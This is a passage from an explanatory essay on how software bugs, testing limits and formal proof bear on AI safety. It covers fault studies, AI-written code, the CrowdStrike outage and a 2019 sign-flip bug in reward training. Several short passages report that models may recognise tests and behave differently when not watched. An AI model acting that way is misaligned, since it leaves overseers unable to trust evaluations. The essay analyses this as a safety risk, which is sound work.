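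The study counted only faults that its search program could recognise, and developers had known about those kinds since 2001. Other kinds may have become more common. Even the faults it covered lasted about two and a half to three years on average. Those likely to cause a crash or a hang in normal use disappeared sooner, which suggests that developers fix what they notice. These long lifetimes support the first premise of the argument about bugs, because thousands of people were reading and running the code while the faults remained.

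The kernel has continued to grow, passing 15 million lines around February 2015 (Pathak, 2018). Size alone is a poor guide to bug density but a better guide to the total number of bugs, because a fast-growing project's bug density must fall sharply to keep the total from rising.

### What size means for an AI system

People usually describe the size of an AI model by its number of weights. Weights are not lines of code, so applying a fault density to them would be meaningless. For example, part of a model might be a square table with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 17 million weights. If a developer changes 4,096 to 8,192, the table holds about 67 million weights, but the program stays the same length. A program of a few hundred lines can run a simple version of a trained language model.

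A larger model may still need more software around it. One chip can run a small model, but developers must divide a large one among many chips, keep those chips synchronised and recover when one breaks. Other programs collect and clean training data, run tests, serve the model to users and connect it to tools. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that the learning code was only a small part of a real machine learning system and the surrounding code was vast. Their paper predates today's language models, but the list of surrounding programs has grown since then.

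A more capable model could also replace some of this software. For example, a developer might have a model sort customer complaints and remove the thousands of hand-written rules that did so before. The system would then have fewer lines of code that could contain bugs, although its behaviour might be harder to check. Without figures from developers, outsiders cannot calculate whether the amount of code has grown as models have become more capable.

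The short programs at the centre of an AI system also deserve more attention than their length suggests. A mistake in the few hundred lines that run a model can affect every answer it gives, whereas one in a much longer program that draws usage charts might affect nobody outside the company. Mistakes in the training code can have a lasting effect on the weights. We would therefore need to know which programs contained the faults, even if we knew the total number.

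### Complexity and tight coupling

Some accident researchers think the way a system's parts depend on each other matters more than its size. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this view to AI, starting from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when operators can't follow how one event leads to another, and coupling is tight when trouble in one part spreads to others too quickly for anyone to intervene.

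An AI system's coupling can matter more for safety than its size. Suppose one system proposes financial trades for a person to approve, while another sends its trades straight to the market. The first would be expected to have more bugs, because its approval screen requires extra code. The second would be expected to cause more harm, because a bug can lose money as fast as the program can send orders.

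Proponents of high reliability theory dispute that such accidents are inevitable. The theory developed from organisations that ran hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident, helped by redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on work by Shrivastava and colleagues that reconciles this theory with the view that accidents are inevitable by considering time. An organisation may begin with good procedures but gradually abandon them while nothing goes wrong, leaving it unprepared for an unusual event that requires them. The complacency of the orbiter's team fits this pattern. An accident that is inevitable only over a thousand years may also be irrelevant to a system that will run for ten years.

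Fault counts give only weak support to the idea that complexity predicts bugs better than size. A common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program's code. Fenton and Ohlsson found that it identified fault-prone modules no better than the number of lines did, largely because longer modules also have more paths. But cyclomatic complexity measures what happens inside a module, whereas Perrow was concerned with connections between parts. Fenton and Ohlsson also tested a measure based on the signals that modules send each other, and found weak support for it. The case for coupling therefore comes mostly from accidents, from which we can learn how failures spread but not how often similar systems were safe.

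Each safety mechanism adds code and connections, so a smaller system is not necessarily a safer one. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators. They conclude that a tool for explaining an AI system's failures can be worth its extra complexity if its errors are limited or its users know when to doubt it. Simply minimising the amount of software would be a bad safety policy, because safety checks are among the easiest components to remove.

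### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools let developers produce more code, which may have more or fewer faults per line than code written by people. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote over 20% of their new code. It also describes a compiler project published by Anthropic, whose Claude model added nearly 500,000 lines to the project within a few weeks, more than anyone could have reviewed carefully in that time.

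*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI coding affects a whole company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

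Quality did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

The total can rise even when the rate falls. For a developer using AI as heavily as the company did in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the chance that any one pull request was a revert fell by about a fifth. As in the program that halved its fault density and grew fourfold, the increase in volume outweighed the drop in the rate. The rate is the better measure of whether AI makes developers careless, but the total also matters to anyone who has to live with the resulting software.

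Reverts also count only the mistakes that somebody notices, and people at the company were reviewing less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is reassuring if the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, but if they missed more mistakes, the code could have become worse without more reverts, particularly through silent faults. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out some loss of quality. They also studied only one company, which had paid for unlimited use of the tools.

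### Defects in AI-written code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected human-written functions from public projects and asked AI models to write each function again from its short description. This gave them 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. They then checked the code with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running it.

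The AI versions had about half as many lines and branches as the human versions. At equal fault density, they would also have about half as many faults, which could be an advantage. But they could also be shorter because they left out checks for unusual inputs that the human programmers had learned to include. The comparison somewhat favors the human programmers, because they knew the rest of their project while the models had only a description.

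The kinds of problem differed as well. AI code had more repetitive minor defects, such as inputs that a function never uses. In Python and Java, it also had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, human code had more of the severe memory errors. The researchers' earlier paper, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code had more high-severity vulnerabilities, a finding that does not extend to C.

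Most of these functions came from older models. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysis tools found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because the tasks were chosen from those most likely to cause problems, but they show that better models have not eliminated such defects.

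Liu and colleagues studied code that developers had adopted. They identified 302,600 AI-written commits, or saved sets of changes, in public projects and ran static analysis before and after each one. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of the tracked issues were still in the latest version of the project. In one case, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed when it reached that line, and a person fixed it three weeks later.

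About 89% of the issues Liu and colleagues found were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it behave wrongly. That leaves roughly 52,000 possible errors and security problems. Some of these are probably false alarms, since even in the Linux study about 39% of the automated reports turned out not to be faults. More importantly, Liu and colleagues did not measure human commits in the same way, so their study shows that AI tools add defects that last, but not that people would have added fewer.

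### AI tools that find and fix bugs

The same tools can also remove faults. In another case from Liu and colleagues, Copilot wrote a command that could have let an attacker run programs on the user's computer, and a developer later removed the weakness with Copilot's help. At the company He and colleagues studied, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes removed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. AI was improving the existing software if the faults were mostly old, but if they were mostly new, part of the developers' extra output went into repairing the rest.

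Linux developers used earlier automatic bug-finders throughout the 2000s. Versions with more fixes that credited such a tool also tended to have more faults removed, but Palix and colleagues thought the tools had only a small effect on the kinds of fault they studied. A bug report improves a program only after someone confirms it, writes a correction and persuades the maintainers to accept it. Most accepted corrections took three to six months to reach a Linux release. A few people did much of the work. In two versions, a single developer wrote 140 of the 253 corrections that credited one of the tools.

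AI models could do better than those tools because they can write fixes as well as report bugs. People must still decide which fixes to trust, and that work may increase. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted Copilot's automatic reviewer, their maintainers handled about 14% more comments on each pull request and 10% more pull requests. Maintainers who fall behind leave known bugs unfixed, and an attacker may find them in the meantime.

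Nobody has shown whether AI tools have increased or reduced the number of faults in software overall. That would require counting the faults AI adds, the faults it removes and the faults people would have added without it, in the same projects and with equally thorough testing. It would also take time, because half of the faults in Linux lasted about two years and much of the AI-written code in these studies is younger than that. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) finds that researchers do not yet understand how AI-written code affects maintenance in the long term.

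Between 2024 and 2026, the codebase at He's company grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. Its fault density would have had to fall by nearly 40% to keep the total number of faults from rising, and the company's revert rate is not enough to determine whether it fell that much.

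## What testing and proof can show about rare bugs

A low count of known bugs may only mean that nobody has found the others. Developers can look for them by testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the results. They can also try to prove mathematically that the program behaves correctly on every input.

### Why tests miss faults

Programmers and testers tend to overlook the same cases. Someone who never thinks of messages longer than 1,000 characters won't handle them in the code or include them in the tests, so the hypothetical chat filter that cuts messages off at that length would pass every one of those tests. The Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error, by contrast, would have shown up in a test of any ordinary thruster firing.

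Trying every input is rarely possible. A program with 60 on/off settings has 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years.

Testing a sample works better in other kinds of engineering. If a bridge has held 40 tonnes, engineers can be fairly sure that it will hold 30. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software doesn't have this continuity. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. The chat filter works on a message of 1,000 characters but may fail on one of 1,001.

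### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a program fails on each task with the same small probability p, and the failures are independent. The probability that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many clean trials would be surprising if the failure rate were really p, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the true failure rate were p or higher, 3/p trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Seeing no failures in that many trials therefore supports a rate below p with 95% confidence.

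Three million clean trials support a failure rate below one in a million. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day and fails on one in a million would still have 100 failures a day. It would handle as many tasks as the entire test in about 43 minutes. To support a rate of less than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean trials.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, and a clean test can't show which. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

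t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. If we count tasks instead of hours, three million clean trials give a 3/103 chance, or about 3%, of getting through the first day's 100 million tasks without a failure. Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable program could be more optimistic, but most of the optimism would come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program will probably last a million must essentially have believed this already.

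These calculations also assume that the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose a fault makes the chat filter fail on one unusual kind of message, which makes up one in 10,000 real messages but only one in 10 million test messages. Three million tests would contain 0.3 such messages on average, so the developer would have a 74% chance of finding no failures. In that case, the developer would claim a failure rate below one in a million when the true rate was 100 times higher, and the service would have 10,000 failures a day. Testing on messages that better match real use would be a much more efficient way to discover this than running more tests of the same kind.

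A failure rate can also change suddenly. Many older programs store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds that will overflow in January 2038. A program with this fault could pass billions of realistic tests before then and fail every time afterwards. Tests would reveal the fault in advance only if a tester set the clock forward past that date.

### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

According to Littlewood and Strigini's summary of Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, about a third of the faults in the large systems he examined each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company with one computer could reasonably ignore such a fault. If eight million computers ran the same program continuously, the fault would cause about 1,600 errors a year, or more than four a day.

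Adams could estimate these rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so had records of how long its software ran. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most collections of fault data don't include usage. He calls Adams's data set tiny but says it is one of the few available to the public. The figure of one third may not hold for modern software.

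Adams concluded that users would often do better to wait for a problem than to install every fix, because a fix can add a new bug and most of the remaining faults would never affect them. This was sensible advice for a customer with one machine, but it is much less suitable for a company whose software runs on millions of machines, or for a fault that could do enormous harm the first time it appeared.

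Rare faults also make testing less productive as it continues. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its removal improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, with all times in the same unit:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure |
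|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Reliability growth models are statistical methods that predict a program's future failures from the times between past ones. By one such model's estimates, a program became less than four times as reliable between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, accept that such models can be accurate when they have enough failure data from realistic use. The models are little help to someone who needs a prediction before people start using the software.

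In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this reasoning to an aircraft system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

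Butler and Finelli also asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had reduced its chance of failing on an input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Running several separately written versions helps only if they rarely fail together, and Butler and Finelli show that proving this takes just as much testing.

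### Whether to demand a number at all

Software can be extremely reliable even if nobody could have shown it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Their argument is about what developers can justifiably claim before a system has been used for a long time.

A developer's good record provides limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and we began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. The assumption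 seems especially doubtful for an AI developer if each new model can do things the last one could not.

*Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

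Twenty years after first writing about the problem, Littlewood and Strigini found that some requirements had become stricter (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). The emergency protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while a proposed newer reactor required no more than one failure in a billion. By the 3/p rule, supporting the older requirement would take 30 million realistic simulated emergencies, or about a year of testing at one per second. The newer requirement would take three billion, or about 95 years at the same rate.

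Some engineers conclude that a numerical requirement wastes effort and invites people to deceive themselves, and they would rather require good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that judging which practices are best means judging which would make accidents rarer, so engineers can't avoid probabilities. They also think the public should know if the calculation shows that nobody can be confident in a system before it enters service.

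In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's view, since they never proposed one limit for all software. How much reliability a developer can show depends on the system, the required failure rate and the budget for tests.

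### Testing AI systems

AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers. They can run thousands of copies of a chat service at once, and a busy service produces hundreds of millions of real examples to sample from. Rarely used safety mechanisms can also be easier to test than constantly running ones. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need 16 days to check whether a system that handles one input a month meets their aircraft standard. A developer could test a shutdown command thousands of times between real uses. To support the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the command would have to work 30,000 times in a row, under conditions as bad as those of a real emergency.

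Developers must also decide whether each answer was right. Checking three million answers by hand, at one minute each, would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time employee. Developers therefore use programs or other AI models as graders, which can make mistakes. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the developer needs 6/p trials instead of 3/p. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made long tests practical, so doubts about the testing software and its judgements had become more important.

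Test conditions can differ from real use in ways that hide bugs. If testers send one message at a time while the real service processes many together, a bug that swaps two users' messages will never appear in the test. Repeating 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each may reveal random variation in the model's answers, but it covers only 1,000 situations, so it isn't equivalent to three million independent trials.

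An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. Ordinary software can be programmed to do the same, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, but a model could learn to do it without any programmer intending it.

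If a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, three million clean trials contain only 300,000 that bear on its normal behaviour. They support a failure rate below one in 100,000 rather than one in a million. If the model recognised every test, the trials would show nothing about how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Developers usually don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it. They can make tests more realistic, or examine samples of real use after release.

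### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precisely written specification. For the chat filter, the specification might be:

for every message m, if danger_score(m) > 0.9, then should_block(m) is true

Nobody could prove this about the original code, because a long message with its dangerous part at the end is a counterexample. Once the programmer stops the code from cutting messages short, the function blocks exactly the messages that score above 0.9, and the proof takes one line. The proof covers messages of every length, including ones no tester would have tried.

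The proof doesn't show that dangerous messages receive high scores. If `danger_score` is a learned model, it might assign a score of 0.2 to instructions for making a weapon. The filter would let them through and still meet its specification, which is a failure of validation rather than verification.

No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Some people have argued that proving an advanced AI system safe is therefore impossible even in principle, because a superintelligent system might be able to run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replies that people can still reason about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. The impossibility result also doesn't stop engineers from choosing designs that are easier to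 prove things about.

One of the best-known successes of proof is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification. The proof rules out some common faults, such as reading past the end of a list in memory. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The seL4 proof is a good reason to think that they now do.

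However, the proof took about 20 person-years, and the Linux kernel is more than 1,700 times as long as the verified kernel. The original proof also assumed that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions of the verified kernel.

### Bugs at the edges of proofs

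In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that coordinate several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system.

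The proved parts held up against people who were trying to break them, which is a good result for proof but less reassuring for users, who depend on the whole system. A bug in a verification tool is particularly troublesome because it can make the tool accept a false claim, which gives people less reason to keep looking for errors.

Littlewood and Strigini anticipated both problems in 1993. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings rather than to the real ones. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes in proofs but considered the mismatch with reality more fundamental. In 2011, they complained that nobody recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Fonseca and colleagues' study provides some of the missing evidence, but it covered only three research systems, too few to establish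 a rate.

### Provable guarantees for AI

Some researchers want to apply formal methods to the effects of AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would have three components: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The guarantee could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

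Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 centimetres, and the world model assumes that it never rises faster than 2 centimetres a minute. If the controller always starts closing the valve at 90 centimetres, and the valve takes three minutes to close, the level can reach at most

90 + 3 × 2 = 96 centimetres

so the system meets its specification. The proof covers every pattern of water use, however strange. But if a storm can raise the level by 5 centimetres a minute, it could reach 105 centimetres and the tank would overflow. The calculation would still be correct for the world it described.

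Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution, for example by assuming that the tank fills faster than anyone has observed. Their supporters argue that testing is a poor defence against powerful AI systems that might search for whatever the tests missed. The failure rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to how often a system will fail against an opponent who can find the one message in a billion that causes a failure and send it repeatedly. A sound proof would rule out any such message within the cases it covers.

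Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the developer must still convince people that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound. He would rather developers spent the time identifying the threats that worry them and working on those directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

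The disagreement depends partly on the claim being proved. "This program can't send data except through the monitor" is a claim about code, and engineers already know how to prove similar claims about small systems. Proving "This system will not help anyone make a biological weapon" would require a model of biology and of what people can do with information, so the critics' objection is much stronger there. Writing a world model could still be useful when the proof is impractical, because it makes people state their assumptions where others can challenge them.

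The cost of proofs is becoming less of an obstacle because AI systems can now write them. Harmonic, an AI company, reported in 2025 that its Aristotle system had produced computer-checked solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, people used Aristotle with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to produce a computer-checked solution to a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. Unlike solutions to competition problems, proofs about large programs are often long and tedious rather than ingenious, but automation could help with those too.

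People don't need to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, because a proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, verifies each step. Even a hostile system can't easily get an invalid proof accepted. People must still trust the checker and carefully read the statement being proved. An AI system asked to verify the chat filter might prove only that the filter always returns either true or false, which is correct but useless. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in what people choose to prove.

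### How a checking tool let the CrowdStrike bug through

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that made more than eight million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which watches computers for attacks, runs inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. It starts early to catch malicious programs that launch during start-up.

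CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of Falcon released that February. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for a new type of detection rule, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as every rule used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st field, because the program then did not need to read the missing value.

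All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. So did the first rules it sent to customers, which ran without incident for months, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. These rules ran an enormous number of times on real computers, but none of those runs tested what would happen if a rule had something other than a wildcard in that field.

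One of the two rules that the company sent out on 19 July did use the 21st input. CrowdStrike checked new rules before release with a program called the Content Validator. The validator relied on the definitions file, which specified 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, which was past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. The definitions, the test data and the validator were meant to be separate safeguards, but none compared the expected number of inputs with the number the code supplied.

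CrowdStrike now makes that comparison when it builds the software, and has added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. Either would have prevented this crash. The company now also tests each field with something other than a wildcard. Tools can check these simple properties for every rule, so engineers didn't need a deep theory of security to rule out the failure.

### Releasing software in stages

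In a staged release, a developer sends an update to a small group of users first, and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already did this for Falcon's program code, beginning with its own computers, as TechTarget reported in *CrowdStrike*. It did not put the detection rules through the same stages because it regarded them as configuration data and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

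The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that kept crashing before they could download the correction. People had to repair many of them by hand. Since the fault crashed computers soon after they received the rule, releasing the rule to even a few hundred first would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger groups, waits to see how each group's computers behave, and gives customers some control over when they receive updates.

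Staged release also helps against rarer faults. Suppose a new version of the chat service fails on one task in a million. If the developer gives it to a random 1% of users, it will handle about a million tasks a day and have a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days. This is the 3/p rule applied to real use. The developer should expect three failures in that time, compared with 300 if everyone had received the new version.

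Releasing software to one group first helps only if someone notices the failures. A crashed computer is hard to miss, but users may not report a filter that lets a harmful message through, especially if they wanted the message. The first group also has to resemble the rest of the users. A company's own employees, for example, may never use the language or the unusual setting that triggers a fault. Some faults appear only at full scale, when many copies of a system compete for the same resources or interact with each other.

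If an update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using, every day of testing it on a small group leaves everyone else exposed. A developer can shorten the stages for urgent updates, but then has less evidence about rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini proposed a related compromise for systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance. They suggested that society could accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, provided people recognise this as a decision about acceptable risk.

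That compromise works for a chat service that occasionally gives a bad answer, because the first failures are tolerable and the developer can learn from them. It doesn't work when a single failure could cause a catastrophe, since that failure could happen even in a 1% release.

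## Bugs in training that leave an AI system capable but wrong

Bugs usually make software worse at its job, so a bug in an AI system might seem less dangerous than a bug in a spacecraft. A model that crashes or produces gibberish can't deceive anyone or help build a weapon. On this view, bugs waste developers' money but don't create dangerous AI.

Many training bugs are obvious, but some are less so. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, the shared software that developers use to train models. About 24% of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash. If a bug changes what a model learns to do without making it less capable, the model could be both competent and harmful. OpenAI accidentally trained a model like this in 2019.

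### How a reversed reward produced fluent, offensive text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They paid people to read four continuations of a passage and choose the best. They trained a reward model on these choices to score continuations, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 towards high scores.

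A high score alone doesn't guarantee readable text. When the researchers trained a model only to score well on positive sentiment, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training assigns to the text, ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write a given text, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the outputs of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so researchers call this the KL penalty. The original GPT-2 had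 learned from ordinary web pages and assigned gibberish a very low probability, so a model that began to favour gibberish would receive a large penalty.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI never published the faulty code. Writer, the pseudonymous co-author of a video script about the incident, suggests that one wrong sign affected the calculation in two places, first in the penalty and then in the total. The total would then have been

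−(r + penalty) = −r − penalty

The penalty changed sign twice and ended up as intended, while the score changed sign only once. Some invented numbers show the difference this makes:

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended: r − penalty | Only the total reversed: −r + penalty | Both reversed: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
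| Gibberish | −1 | 6 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

The cheerful sentence gets the highest reward under the intended formula. Reversing only the total would have made gibberish the best choice, as the objection about broken AI predicts. With both signs reversed, the best choice is the fluent sentence that people would dislike most. The researchers had told the people choosing continuations to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

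Human feedback probably made this worse. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting people's choices during training and used them to update the reward model. The faulty run seems to have worked this way, because they suggest that one of these people could have stopped it. Each correct judgement would have helped the reward model recognise offensive text. Because the sign was reversed, training would then have rewarded that text more reliably, so more careful raters would have produced a more offensive model.

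The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The raters must have seen the text much earlier, since OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving a judgement at about 30 minutes. But the raters had no way to stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues recommend something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

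GPT-2 was a small model by current standards. In this experiment it wrote about a sentence at a time, and the faulty version harmed nobody outside the laboratory. One incident can't establish how often such bugs occur, but this one shows that a serious bug can leave a model competent. GPT-2 had learned to write fluently before the experiment, and the KL penalty was meant to preserve that ability. Any method that protects a model's abilities while developers change its behaviour can also protect them when the change is a mistake.

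### Why faults in training are hard to see

Anyone who read the faulty model's output would have noticed the problem. Many other training bugs have no such obvious effect, and the program appears to work.

Learning partly compensates for mistakes in the training program. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and it can often do this even if another part of the program is faulty. Wen and colleagues describe a program that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model for further training but swapped the rows and columns in 32 of its tables of weights. The tables were square, so they still had the right shape. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell as training continued, and the run passed an automatic check for stable training. The check did not compare the starting loss with the correct value, which an engineer could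 have used to spot the error immediately.

Training results are also noisy. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, even with the same random seeds. If a new model scores one point lower than expected, its developers can't easily tell whether the cause is a bug or chance, and repeating a run that takes months is too expensive. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty program whose loss stayed close to the correct program's for many steps. The low-precision arithmetic that speeds up training also creates rounding errors, which can look much like the effects of a bug.

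Developers also have no exact answer to compare a trained model with. An accountant can calculate what a payroll program should pay each employee, but nobody can calculate the correct weights for a language model. A developer may be pleased with a model without knowing that a bug made it worse.

Rounding can stop most of a model from learning. One common 16-bit format stores numbers to only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. In one configuration with corrections of roughly this size, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, although the loss looked normal. In another configuration, the program calculated the loss without the marker that ends a reply, so the model learned what to write but not when to stop.

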